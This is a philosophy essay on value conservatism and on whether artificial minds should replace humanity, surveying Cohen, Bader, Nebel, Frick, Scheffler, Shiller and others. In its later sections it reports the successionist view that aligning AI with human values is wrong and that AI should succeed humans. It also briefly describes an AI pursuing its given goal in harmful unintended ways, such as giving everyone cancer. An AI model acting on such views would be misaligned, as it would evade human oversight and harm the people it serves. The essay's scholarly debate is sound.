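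People judging an actual proposal can estimate a premium in the same way. They can ask how good an alternative would have to be for them to build it on an empty site, and how much better it would have to be for them to pull down what is already there. They should do this before they see the scores for the proposed replacement, so that they can't choose the premium that gives the answer they want.

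Quigley also describes a threshold for when to start considering a replacement. Someone might not think about moving house until her current one caused her a certain amount of trouble. Until then she would miss some large improvements because she wasn't looking for them. But once the roof leaked badly enough, she might compare houses on their merits and move to one that was only slightly better. If she instead required a premium, meaning that a new house had to be better by a certain amount, she would consider every offer but refuse small improvements. Quigley thinks people may use both kinds of threshold. A threshold for considering replacements makes sense for a busy person, but it doesn't help a council that already has a proposal to decide on.

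### Fixed, proportional and rising premiums

Bader asks how the premium depends on a thing's value. It could be the same for everything, be a fixed share of the value, or rise faster or more slowly than the value. The table compares four rules, each of which gives a thing worth 100 a premium of 20. The last three columns show the value a replacement must exceed.

| Premium | How to work it out | Old thing worth 10 | Old thing worth 100 | Old thing worth 1,000 |
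|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always 20 | 30 | 120 | 1,020 |
| Proportional | A fifth of the value | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Rising faster than value | The value squared, divided by 500 | 10.2 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Rising more slowly than value | Twice the square root of the value | 16.3 | 120 | 1,063 |

With a fixed premium, a replacement for a minor sketch must be three times as good, while a replacement for a masterpiece need only be 2 per cent better. Most people who want to conserve things would want the reverse. The rule under which the premium rises faster than value comes closest to this, since it lets people replace sketches almost freely and makes masterpieces very hard to replace.

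The choice of rule also matters when everything at stake already exists and we can't save it all. Bader works out what each rule favors in such cases. Suppose someone can save either a painting worth 90 or ten sketches worth 10 each from a burning gallery. A maximizer saves the sketches, which are worth 100 in total. So does a conservative with a proportional premium, which raises both totals by a fifth. But if the premium rises faster than value, the painting might count for 106.2 and the sketches for only 102. The conservative then saves the painting, even though the sketches are worth 10 more.

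A fixed premium has the opposite problem. If the premium is 20, a sketch worth 10 counts for 30 and a painting worth 100 counts for 120. Five sketches then count for 150, so the conservative would save them and let the painting burn, even though it is worth twice as much as all five together.

To apply these rules, people must also decide what counts as one thing. Suppose a dinner service has twelve plates, each worth 5. With a fixed premium of 20, it counts for 80 as a single service but 300 as twelve separate plates. With a proportional premium of 20%, it counts for 72 either way. This consistency is a considerable advantage. Under a fixed premium, someone who wanted to keep a row of old houses could strengthen the case just by listing them separately. Under a premium that rises faster than value, they could do so by listing the whole row as one thing. No rule in the table gives masterpieces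 more than proportional protection and also produces the same answer however people count.

### When the outcome depends on the route

One of Bader's difficulties for the formula arises when there are several possible replacements. Suppose the sculptor could turn the old statue into one worth 115 or one worth 130, and every existing statue has a premium of 20. Under the formula, he should make the one worth 130. But if he mistakenly casts the one worth 115, he should not then melt it to cast the better one, because the gain of 15 is less than the premium of 20. Whether the town ends up with the statue worth 130 therefore depends on whether it first had the one worth 115.

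Bader finds it strange that the mistake seems to disappear. Before the sculptor started, 115 was a worse result than 130, but once the statue exists he has nothing to correct. A conservative can reply that the sculptor did make a mistake, and that the result is 15 units worse because of it. Melting a second statue wouldn't undo that. Someone who marries the wrong person may likewise acquire reasons to stay that she wouldn't have had if she had chosen better.

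The order in which offers arrive can affect the outcome even when nobody makes a mistake. If someone first offers the sculptor a design worth 121, he should accept it, because the gain is 21. He should then refuse anything worth less than 141, including the design worth 130 when it arrives a month later. So a conservative who expects better offers has a strong reason to wait. A rival who dislikes the better design also has a reason to get a mediocre one accepted first.

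Nebel sketches a possible justification for comparing everything with what exists at the time. It draws on the philosopher Larry Temkin's view that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. If so, there may be no single ranking of all the possible statues from worst to best, and people need a starting point for comparing them, which Nebel suggests could be the status quo. For example, a committee filling a vacancy can compare each applicant with leaving the post empty, and appoint the one who would be the greatest improvement. Using the status quo in this way would explain why the sculptor's choices change when the statue in front of him changes. But the justification relies on a controversial view about goodness, and Nebel says only that it is worth considering.

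The size of the steps matters too. Suppose five successive recastings would each add 15 units, taking the statue from 100 to 175. The sculptor should refuse each one, because 15 is less than the required 20. But if he could go from 100 to 175 in one recasting, he should do it, because 75 is more than 20.

A conservative is right to treat the two plans differently, because the single recasting destroys one statue and the series destroys five. If each loss counts for 20, the losses in the series total 100, which is more than its gain of 75.

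But the four statues in the middle will exist only if the sculptor makes them. On Bader's reading, Cohen gave the premium only to things that exist whatever we choose. When the sculptor is deciding whether to start, only the first statue gets the premium, so he would lose 20 and gain 75 over the whole series, and he should begin. He will never finish, though. Once the statue worth 160 exists, the last step would gain only 15, so he will stop. If he foresees this when he has the statue worth 145, he will stop there, because going on would get him only to 160. The same reasoning applies at 130, 115 and 100, so a sculptor who can see ahead will never start unless he can bind himself to go through with all five recastings.

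A college differs from a statue because its members can usually reform it without destroying it. No single reform is a replacement, so none has to clear the threshold, even though together they may leave nothing of the old college. Someone who wants to replace a college therefore has a reason to proceed by small reforms, rather than propose one large improvement as they would for a statue. People judging the reforms can guard against this tactic by comparing the college they have now with the one the whole series would produce, and applying the premium to that change.

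### The replacement's own premium

Suppose the sculptor melts the old statue to make one worth 110. Beforehand, this looks like a loss of 10 units, because he gives up 100 plus a premium of 20 and gets 110. But if existing things have extra value, the new statue also has a premium of 20 once it exists. Looking back, he gave up 120 and got 130. Bader concludes that the sculptor should dread the replacement beforehand and be pleased with it afterwards, though he has learned nothing in between.

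The sculptor can't solve the problem by counting both premiums from the start. They would cancel out, leaving 110 against 100, and he would be back to maximizing. Bader suggests that Cohen might refuse to count a premium that depends on the sculptor's own choice. That would exclude the premium from the decision, but Bader sees no reason for the sculptor to ignore it when he looks back.

People sometimes change their attitudes in this way without being confused. A woman who had a baby at fifteen may love the child and be glad he exists, yet think she should have waited. But her gladness comes largely from her relation to him, whereas the sculptor's new statue need not mean anything to anyone.

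A better answer is that the premium isn't extra value in the statue. Nebel thinks conservatives should deny that a reason to preserve something is just a reason to promote value, but he allows that the world may be better in one respect when people do what they have reason to do. In his example, two strangers are drowning, and you can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Taking it has the better outcome if you count only deaths, but Nebel thinks the outcome may be better overall if you leave it with her, because you then act rightly.

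In the same way, if the sculptor spares the old statue, the world may be better because he preserved something he had reason to preserve. If he melts it, he has preserved nothing, and the new statue doesn't gain any extra value that could make up for the loss. He now has a reason not to melt the new statue, but that is no reason to be glad that he melted the old one, so his judgment is the same before and after. Nebel concedes that consequentialists are unlikely to accept this, since they think an act is right because its outcome is good and can't also say that the outcome is good because the act is right.

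Treating the premium as extra value also has an odd result when the replacement is inevitable. Suppose a city is bound to replace a bridge worth 100 with one worth 110. Both bridges then have a premium, whatever anyone does. If the premium is 20% of a bridge's value, the total rises from 120 to 132, an improvement of 12, where a maximizer would count only 10. Bader notes that we should be grateful for an inevitable replacement if its premium is larger than the old thing's. But it is hard to believe that conservatives should welcome the loss of the old bridge more than maximizers do.

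### Penalties for bad things

The problem Bader raises for penalizing existing bad things gets worse with each replacement. If a town applies a penalty of 3, it has reason to replace an ugly tower block worth −10 with one worth −12, and then to replace that with one worth −14. After ten such replacements, it has a block worth −30.

The town could avoid this by clearing the site, since an empty site worth 0 is better than any of the blocks. But it may need housing, in which case every option is a building. The town could also look ahead and see where the series leads, but each step would still look like an improvement when the time came to take it. The safest solution is to have no penalty, so that the town replaces a bad thing only with something better.

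Quigley's account goes further and gives extra weight to keeping some bad things. He bases the reason to keep things on the harm of breaking people's attachments, and people can be attached to an ugly block. If losing it would hurt its residents by 3 units, the town should not replace it with one worth −8, because the total would be −11, which is worse than keeping the block. On this account, replacements never make the town worse, though it may be slow to improve.

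### Very large improvements

Bader's formula implies that **a sufficiently valuable replacement overcomes any finite premium**, though Bader doesn't discuss what happens when replacements become vastly better. An existing thing's value plus a finite premium is some definite number. If there is no limit to how valuable a replacement could be, some possible replacement is worth more than that number, and under the formula we should accept it. This holds whether the premium is fixed, proportional or steeply rising, because each of these rules gives a finite figure for any particular thing.

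Raising the premium only postpones the replacement. Suppose the best statue anyone can make is worth 100 today, and that value doubles every decade. The old statue will be replaced within ten years if it counts for 1.2 times its value, and in about a century if it counts for a thousand times its value.

If the premium on existing things is finite, a large enough improvement justifies replacing them. Most conservatives want this result for statues. Cohen said that the disposition to conserve has limits, and Quigley says that we should not pass up very large improvements. But the result is unacceptable for people. Hardly anyone thinks that a landlord may kill a tenant as long as the next tenant will be happy enough. A finite premium therefore can't explain why it is wrong to kill one person to make room for another.

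Someone who wants to rule out every replacement, however good, has to change one of the assumptions behind this result. One option is to say that the existing thing has a status that isn't part of the sum and that no gain can outweigh. A rule against destroying the thing unless the gain is more than a million only sets a premium of a million, so a large enough gain would still justify replacing it.

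Another option is to limit how much the replacement's value can count. For example, suppose that a replacement worth *y* counts for

150*y* / (*y* + 50).

A statue worth 100 still counts for 100, but one worth 1,000 counts for about 143, and no statue counts for as much as 150. With a premium of 20, the sculptor should now refuse anything worth 200 or less. With a premium of 50 or more, he should refuse everything. The drawback is that huge differences in value almost disappear. A statue worth 10,000 counts for about 149.3 and one worth a million for just under 150, so the sculptor would have almost no reason to prefer the second. People who find that absurd could instead limit which kinds of value count. On Nebel's object-affecting principle, for instance, we have no reason to make the new statue for its own sake, however good it would be. But benefits to the people who would see it count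 without limit, so large enough benefits could still justify melting the old one.

The remaining option is to keep both, and here even a small premium can change the decision. Suppose the sculptor could use all the bronze for a new statue worth 1,000, or keep the old one, worth 100, and make a smaller new one worth 890. Keeping both gives him 990, so a maximizer would melt the old statue. The conservative adds a premium of 20 for the old statue, which brings the total to 1,010, and so would keep both. In general, the conservative should keep both whenever doing so reduces the new statue's value by less than the old one's value plus its premium, in this case 120. That limit stays the same however valuable the new statue is.

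### Status or extra weight

Bader thinks that giving existing things extra value is unlikely to protect them. Cohen complained that maximizers treat a statue as a mere container for its beauty. If a statue worth 100 units gets a premium of 20, it is still a container, now holding 120 units, and the sculptor will still melt it for a statue worth 121. Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect. He also mentions a view on which value always belongs to a particular bearer, so the value of a new statue can't make up for the loss of the old one's.

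He doesn't think Cohen meant this. Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism, and he thought it could affect which of several things to save when we can't save them all. Both points suggest that Cohen was adding up value. Nebel disagrees, and accepts Cohen's statement that he opposes judging acts only by their consequences.

A defender of weighing can first point to choices that status doesn't settle. If a fire threatens two statues that both have the status, a passer-by who can carry only one has to choose between them. If she chooses the more valuable one, she is weighing. A similar problem arises when a historic building becomes a fire trap. If danger can override its status, somebody has to decide how much danger is enough, which is another threshold. If it can't, people have to live with the danger.

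Appealing to status does not solve the problem about routes either. If the sculptor wrongly makes the statue worth 115, it has the same status as any other existing statue, so he still may not melt it to make the one worth 130. If nothing can outweigh that status, he may not melt it even to make one worth 1,000, and the outcome depends even more on what he happened to make first.

Bader's objection about hindsight counts against giving the statue extra value, but a defender can meet it by attaching the premium to the reason to preserve the statue instead, as Sass does. The formula stays the same, and the sculptor still refuses 115 and accepts 130. But the formula can't protect something against every possible improvement. The defender could keep it for statues and bridges, where it seems right to accept a great enough improvement, and say that people have a status that no improvement can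 outweigh. She would then need two principles where Cohen hoped to manage with one, and would have to decide which applies to things such as colleges, which are made up of people but aren't people themselves.

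## What there is to conserve when the existing thing is humanity

Like a college, humanity consists of people without being a person, but it is harder to say what humanity is. Someone who wants artificial minds to replace humanity may mean the people now alive, the species, the things people do, or the kind of creature they are. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds that philosophers don't agree on what the word means. In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living people taken together, so it ends when the last human being dies. Nick Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could continue without any human beings.

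### What could be lost, and how

Four things are worth separating:

- **Living persons** are the roughly eight billion individuals alive now.
- **The species** is *Homo sapiens* as something that lasts while its members come and go.
- **Human practices and culture** include languages, sciences, religions, songs, sports and ways of bringing up children.
- **Human nature** is the set of traits typical of people, including their envy and their short lives.

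Artificial minds could take humanity's place in four ways. Somebody could *kill* everyone. *Births could end*, and the last people would die of old age. In *gradual displacement*, people live on and have children while artificial minds take over work, government, and most science and art. In *transformation*, people alter themselves or their descendants until the result is no longer human.

The table shows which of Nebel's three conservative grounds give a reason against each kind of loss. An existential reason requires that the thing exists and has final value. An attitudinal reason requires that someone values it, and an object-affecting reason requires that keeping the thing is good for it. A question mark means that philosophers dispute whether anything can be good for a species or a practice. The row for practices assumes that nobody else takes them up.

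| | Killing | End to births | Gradual displacement | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living persons | All three | None | None | All three, if the person doesn't survive the change |
| The species | Existential, attitudinal, object-affecting (?) | Existential, attitudinal, object-affecting (?) | None | Existential, attitudinal, object-affecting (?), if the result is a different species |
| Practices and culture | Existential, attitudinal, object-affecting (?) | Existential, attitudinal, object-affecting (?) | The same, for practices that people give up | The same, for practices that the changed people give up |
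| Human nature | Existential, attitudinal | Existential, attitudinal | None | Existential, attitudinal |

"None" means only that value conservatism gives no reason to object. Gradual displacement might still leave people poor or powerless, which is a strong objection on other grounds.

### An end to births

Suppose everyone alive freely decides not to have children. They live long, comfortable lives, and artificial minds look after the last of them. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. In the childless world nobody dies too soon, so if something is wrong with it, the reason must be that nobody comes afterwards.

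Philosophers disagree about whether that is bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so this extinction would not be bad. On "further-loss" views, what the world loses afterwards also counts. "Pro-extinctionists" think a world without us would be better. A value conservative who objects to the childless world needs a further-loss view, and must say what existing thing is lost.

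If everyone chose to stop having children, humanity would end, but nobody's life would be shortened. So the thing to conserve can't be the people now alive. It also can't be the children who are never born, because they never exist. Nebel's principle protects people who already exist, but it gives a couple no reason to have a baby for the baby's sake. Quigley's appeal to broken attachments doesn't help much either, because the last generation may be content with its choice.

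### Frick on the value of humanity

Frick thinks that humanity itself would be lost, and that we should sustain it for its final value, not in order to add happy lives. The things he says make humanity valuable include its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. The right responses to a thing's final value include cherishing and protecting it, which don't commit us to wanting more things of that kind. So we have a reason to make sure enough people are born for humanity to go on flourishing, but no reason to maximize their number.

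Frick's view differs from maximizing happy lives. Suppose many trillions of people all live at once and humanity then dies out, or the same number live one generation after another. Someone who only wants more happy lives has no reason to prefer the second history, but Frick does.

Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's point about not wanting more makes sense only for individual humans, because there is just one humanity and nobody could want more of it. But if the point is about individuals, someone can respect them all, decline to create any more, and let humanity die out. She also suggests a comparison that seems to answer this objection. A person who values a forest needn't plant a second one, but does have to replace the trees as they die. Frick can say that humanity is valuable in the way the forest is, and that the number of people, like the number of trees, matters only as far as the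 whole needs them.

Frick then has to say how many people humanity needs. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. She thinks two people would be too few, and that humanity would be over although the species still existed. Frick's argument gives a reason to prevent an end to births. But if one billion people could keep up everything on his list, it gives no reason to keep the population at eight billion or to prevent a steep fall in births.

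Some people doubt that a species can have value, because it has no feelings or point of view. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep humanity for humanity's own good. Frick needs only the claim that humanity has final value, and a college or a constitution can have that without feeling anything.

It is less clear that the value lies in the *species*. Frick himself imagines successive human generations that never learn earlier ones existed, so each starts from scratch. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. People go on eating and breeding, but they lose complex language and create no more art or science. If we think humanity has ended in these cases, we care about more than the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

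A successionist can argue that artificial minds might have everything Frick lists as making humanity valuable, such as language and science, and to a higher degree. The best reply uses Cohen's distinction between a valuable thing and the value it has. Language and science may explain why humanity is valuable, but humanity itself may also be something we should keep. This reply is only as strong as the case for particular valuing, which is valuing a thing as the particular thing it is and not only for the value it has. Someone who rejects that case can accept Frick's whole account and still welcome artificial minds that have more of the qualities he lists.

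### Scheffler on caring what comes after us

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, starts from what people already care about. He finds four kinds of reason for wanting human generations to continue:

- **Love.** Many people love humanity, and its destruction would distress them as the loss of a loved person would.
- **Interest.** Much of what people do would lose its value if humanity were about to die out. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, the whole world becomes infertile, a prospect that Scheffler thinks most people would find unbearably depressing. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cure for cancer.
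- **Valuation.** People value singing, friendship, family celebrations and good jokes, and all of these would end with us.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives.

These reasons give an attitudinal conservative grounds to object to the childless world. People can't yet value successors they aren't acquainted with, but they can value science or friendship now and want it to last, which requires someone to carry it on.

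Greaves asks why we should love humanity in the first place, and she also objects to Scheffler's reasons of interest. If these reasons are only that our own lives go better when others come after us, she thinks it would be grotesque to give them much weight compared with the happiness of quadrillions of future people. Scheffler denies that he means this and says we have an interest in our successors' survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then repeat either the reasons of love and valuation or the ordinary moral claim that future people matter. She may be right that four reasons are too many, but a conservative needs only two of them, love and valuation.

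### Whether the successors have to be human

Scheffler says that what matters to us is a chain of generations in which each produces the next "in the familiar way". Crocker (2021) doubts this in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* and tests it with two stories.

In the first, aliens kidnap the population of Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing about life on Earth. These descendants are biologically human, and we might still love them as members of our species and wish them well. But they don't share our projects or pass on anything we value, so Crocker thinks the other three reasons no longer apply.

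In the second scenario, the last people in James's infertile world are in their seventies when a spaceship crashes. The aliens are curious and good at languages, and soon they are arguing with the old people about whether Hamlet was mad. One of them helps a man with his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the old people would still regret the end of their species, but much less than if their culture were dying with them. He concludes that most of Scheffler's reasons concern culture more than human descent. He thinks that if artificial minds took the aliens' place, nearly everything would depend on whether they could be conscious.

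Even conscious artificial minds could carry on only part of what people do. They could finish a proof that a human mathematician had begun, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer, because they have no cells. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on our biological limits, and that they might lose their value if enhancement changed those limits too much. Athletic contests are a clear example, since completing a marathon would hardly be an achievement for a machine that can't get tired.

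That leaves love, which seems most closely tied to human beings. *On the Love for Humanity and Future Generations* (2025) argues that people's reactions to different possible futures reveal a direct concern for humanity that deserves to be called love. Scheffler quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wanted animals descended from his own species to continue the "great biological and spiritual adventure", whatever other creatures might be like. Bennett called this preference unprincipled. Wallace thinks that we love humanity in an "enriched" sense, as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. On his account, Calgary's kidnapped descendants would not be quite what we love, because they have lost the culture, and neither would Bob's alien friend, who never belonged to the species.

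### Human nature because it is ours

Cohen wanted to keep human nature, faults and all. Even if genetic treatments could remove bad features such as envy, he would not want to remove every one, because our faults are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish. He wanted to preserve human beings both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us".

Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, think the second reason is the one to build on. Blind evolution produced our traits, which could easily have been different, and it is hard to explain why they should be valuable in themselves. People need not explain this if they favour human nature because it is their own, as they favour their families. In a companion chapter, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu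 (2016) describe a man who can save from drowning either two strangers or one person who turns out to be his brother. He may save his brother without believing that his brother is worth more than the strangers.

But he may not choose to save one person over the other because that person shares his race. So anyone who favours humans has to explain why membership of a species is more like kinship than like race. Bernard Williams thought no explanation was necessary, because hearing that there are human beings in a burning building is reason enough to try to rescue them. Pugh and colleagues object that a racist could say the same about race. They add that if the humans inside were permanently unconscious, the thought that they are human would move us much less, so we were probably responding to the fact that they were *persons*, beings with capacities such as self-awareness and autonomy.

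They use two more fire cases to test whether being human counts for anything extra. In one, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly extraterrestrial who is a person, and they think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the other, both the human and the extraterrestrial are persons, and it seems permissible to save the human.

They justify that choice with Hurka's account of partiality, on which people may favour their fellow citizens only if they share a history that has produced something good. A former SS soldier may not favour his old comrades, because their shared history is evil. A man has no such reason to favour an exact copy of his wife, because he has no history with the copy. Humans have a history that no other creature shares, in which they developed the capacities that make them persons. Most people believe this history has done more good than harm.

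It is less clear how much this reason can justify. Pugh and colleagues call it very weak, and suggest it counts only after we have met our duties to all persons, human or not. Yet Kahane and colleagues also say that we could save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilization, at least up to a point. The two claims are consistent if both civilizations have the same number of persons and the aliens merely have better art and science. If there were twice as many aliens, a weak reason would not be enough to justify saving humanity, and the argument would have to rely more on the comparison with the drowning brother.

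The weakness may not matter much in the childless world. If people keep having children instead of leaving the planet to artificial minds that don't exist yet, they harm no one, because a mind isn't harmed by never being created. Kahane and colleagues conclude that even a modest partiality could then justify refusing to replace humans with superior successors, although an impartial judge would see the replacement as a clear benefit.

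If Cohen's particular valuing is right, everyone has a reason to keep humanity, including a visitor from another galaxy. Partiality, by contrast, gives a reason only to humans, so a visitor who prefers the artificial minds has not overlooked anything. Kindness may still lead the visitor to consider what humans want, just as a stranger might return Cohen's eraser. Once artificial minds have a history of their own, they may have the same kind of reason to favour each other.

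Partiality may also permit people to keep humanity going without requiring them to. If everyone has freely decided against having children, a permission that nobody wants to use is no objection to their decision. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to shift eventually towards ending the species sooner, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. On Frick's argument, by contrast, even a generation that has lost interest in humanity has a reason to continue it.

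### Continuing humanity or replacing it

Whether humanity would survive if artificial minds took our place can depend on how we define "humanity", but the definition doesn't settle what we have reason to keep. A successionist might say that artificial minds would be humanity's descendants and so would not replace it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the risk of human extinction, uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, which makes its survival in such a case true by definition. Someone who wanted there to be human children in a thousand years would be just as disappointed if there were none, even if humanity had survived in this wider sense.

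Humanity can change in some ways and still continue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages, appreciates most of our culture and has minds like ours. It would be odd to mourn this as our extinction. Sauchelli thinks the difficulty is defining "us" in a way that includes these descendants but excludes a dangerous artificial intelligence.

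Kahane and colleagues suggest a model from theories of personal identity. An old man may remember nothing of being ten. But he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being ten, so an overlapping chain of memories connects the old man with the boy. In the same way, humanity could change completely over many generations and still share one history with us, as long as each stage is closely connected with the next. On this view, partiality gives us reason to oppose sudden, radical transformations but not gradual ones.

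Gradual change isn't enough for humanity to continue, though. If births fall by 1 per cent a year while the number of artificial minds rises, humanity is just slowly shrinking alongside something else. Each generation also has to raise or teach the next, and the next has to adopt at least some of its practices and care about them. Crocker's aliens do this to a surprising extent, but a program that stored every human book without caring about any of them would not.

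Even these links to human culture don't make a replacement harmless. A conqueror can learn the songs of a people he has wiped out, and may come to love them, but the people are still dead. Cultural continuity can therefore answer an objection about the loss of culture, but not the objection to killing.

Uploading, which means copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer, is harder to classify. Sauchelli contrasts two views of what we are. On *animalism*, each of us is a living human organism, so uploading kills the person if it destroys the organism, however well the copy remembers her life. On the *psychological approach*, each of us is something like a mind, so the person may survive in the computer, transformed. Many people think they would go with their brain if a surgeon moved it to another body. This favours the psychological approach, but uploading, unlike a transplant,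 need not preserve the brain.

Finneron-Burns holds a stricter view, that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She thinks humanity would end if uploads or artificial minds took over completely, even if they could do everything we can. Her best explanation of why bodies matter is that we feel kinship with our own kind. That gives humans a reason to regret the change, but she has not shown that an outsider should.

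The comparison with personal identity also fails when humanity branches. Theories of the kind Kahane and colleagues describe usually say that a later person is you only if nobody else is equally continuous with you. But if some of our descendants were biological and others artificial, nobody would say that the split had ended humanity. Both could continue it, as two branches can continue a family. If the biological branch then died out, the success of the artificial one wouldn't show that nothing had been lost.

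## Judging the argument that better artificial minds should replace humanity

A successionist can agree that something would be lost when the last human being died and still think the loss worthwhile. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Artificial minds could be far better off than human beings, or far more excellent.
2. If we can bring something of much greater value into existence, we have a strong reason to do so.
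3. Land, energy and materials are limited, so whatever goes to sustaining human beings can't also sustain artificial minds.
4. So human beings should give way to artificial minds.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone could accept the first three steps and still think the reason to keep humanity is stronger than the reason to create its successors. A successionist therefore also has to show that no reason to keep humanity outweighs the gain from replacing it.

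### Three versions

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful defence of replacing humanity in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for love, and to leave out vices such as cruelty. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival rather than well-being, and humans need a lot of food and space. Shiller concludes that once artificial creatures can live significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and let them have the planet.

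He rules out killing anyone or forcing the change on people who don't want it. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He also accepts that couples may have a right to natural children, and that refusing to replace ourselves might not be wrong. He claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

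Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, puts more weight on what minds can achieve. He organized an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The symposium was on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it. He asked: if AI could carry the flame much further and create forms of moral value that we can't imagine, shouldn't we let it? The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

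In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose artificial successors only as a fallback. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. If runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction very likely anyway, they would build humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people. They argue that even robots without consciousness would preserve part of what is valuable, because such robots could act morally and might one day restart life or speed up its evolution. Since the proposal applies only when extinction is very likely, it doesn't support replacing a humanity that could survive.

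Other people want humans to become something else. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the new label "AI successionism" hides this group, many of whom reject successionism because they want to become the superior beings themselves. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. Torres (2025) reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Whether such a transformation destroys anyone depends on whether the same people still exist afterwards.

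### Whether the successors would be worthy

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, the philosopher Alexandre Erler doubts the first premise. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a superintelligence that had destroyed humanity might be a tolerable heir, which Erler finds unlikely. In the standard scenarios, people build a powerful system as a tool, and it pursues a goal they gave it in a way they never intended, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody designed such a system to have value of its own, so there is little reason to expect that it would.

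Erler also doubts that a world without consciousness would be worth much. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we wrote great novels or became brilliant at chess. He sees a planet of unconscious machines that advanced every science and art beyond present levels as similar, since nobody would be there to notice.

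Erler's doubts are a strong reason not to welcome whatever system happens to displace us, but they don't undermine Shiller's thesis, because Shiller assumes that the successors are conscious and live well. Erler grants that the reasons for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, observes that successionists often conflate the claim that some form of succession may someday be desirable with the claim that the forms likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good. Shiller's argument supports at most the first claim.

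It may also be very hard to find out whether a successor is conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test in which people ask a machine how it understands ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body. They think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Models trained on human writing can produce text about these ideas whether or not they experience anything.

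Someone who maximizes expected value could favor replacing humanity even while unsure whether its artificial successors would be conscious. Suppose the human future is worth 100, and an artificial one would be worth 1,000 if the successors were conscious and nothing if they weren't. Replacement has the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious is above one in ten. If the chance is one in two, its expected value is 500. But suppose waiting would settle the question and reduce the value of a conscious artificial future to 990. We could then replace humanity only if the successors turned out to be conscious, which raises the expected value to 545. So even someone who maximizes expected value should wait, unless the stakes are much greater or the delay would lose much more value.

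### Admiring excellence and creating it

According to the second premise, if we recognize that something would be valuable, we have a reason to create it. If Scanlon is right that the appropriate response to value differs from case to case, this step needs an argument.

An average violinist who hears a child prodigy play has reason to admire the child, and it would be petty of her to keep the child out of an audition. She should also step in if the child is about to shut her own fingers in a car door. But none of this gives the violinist a reason to bring more prodigies into the world, let alone to move out of her house so that one can practise there.

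Successionists often appeal to reasons of this kind. Vox reports that they think it is wrong to suppress the machines, or even to align them with human values. That might be a good objection to how people treat an excellent artificial mind that already exists, but if people decide not to build one, there is nobody to suppress. The podcast notes for Faggella's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* also refer to intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", but a mind that doesn't exist can't deserve anything yet.

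### From not harming to benefiting

Shiller does supply an argument. He starts from our duties to people who will live long after us:

1. It is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a comparatively small benefit to ourselves, for example by heating the climate.
2. Our policies also affect who will be born. If we burn less fuel, different people will exist, so the people who live in the hotter world aren't worse off than they would have been.
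3. The duty therefore can't be a duty not to make particular people worse off. It must be a duty not to choose a future with less well-being over one with more.
4. If we have that duty, we should expect to have an equal duty to choose more well-being over less.
5. So if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who they are.

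He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future do some good and some harm. If only the harms counted, nearly all such policies would be wrong, so the benefits must count too.

Shiller's argument avoids a common reply to successionists, that an artificial mind isn't wronged if nobody creates it, because the human children of the next century don't exist yet either. If somebody is going to inhabit the planet, Shiller can ask why it shouldn't be those who would have the best lives. A conservative who prefers human children has to base that preference on something that already exists, such as humanity or people's attachment to it, because the children themselves have no stronger claim to exist than artificial minds do.

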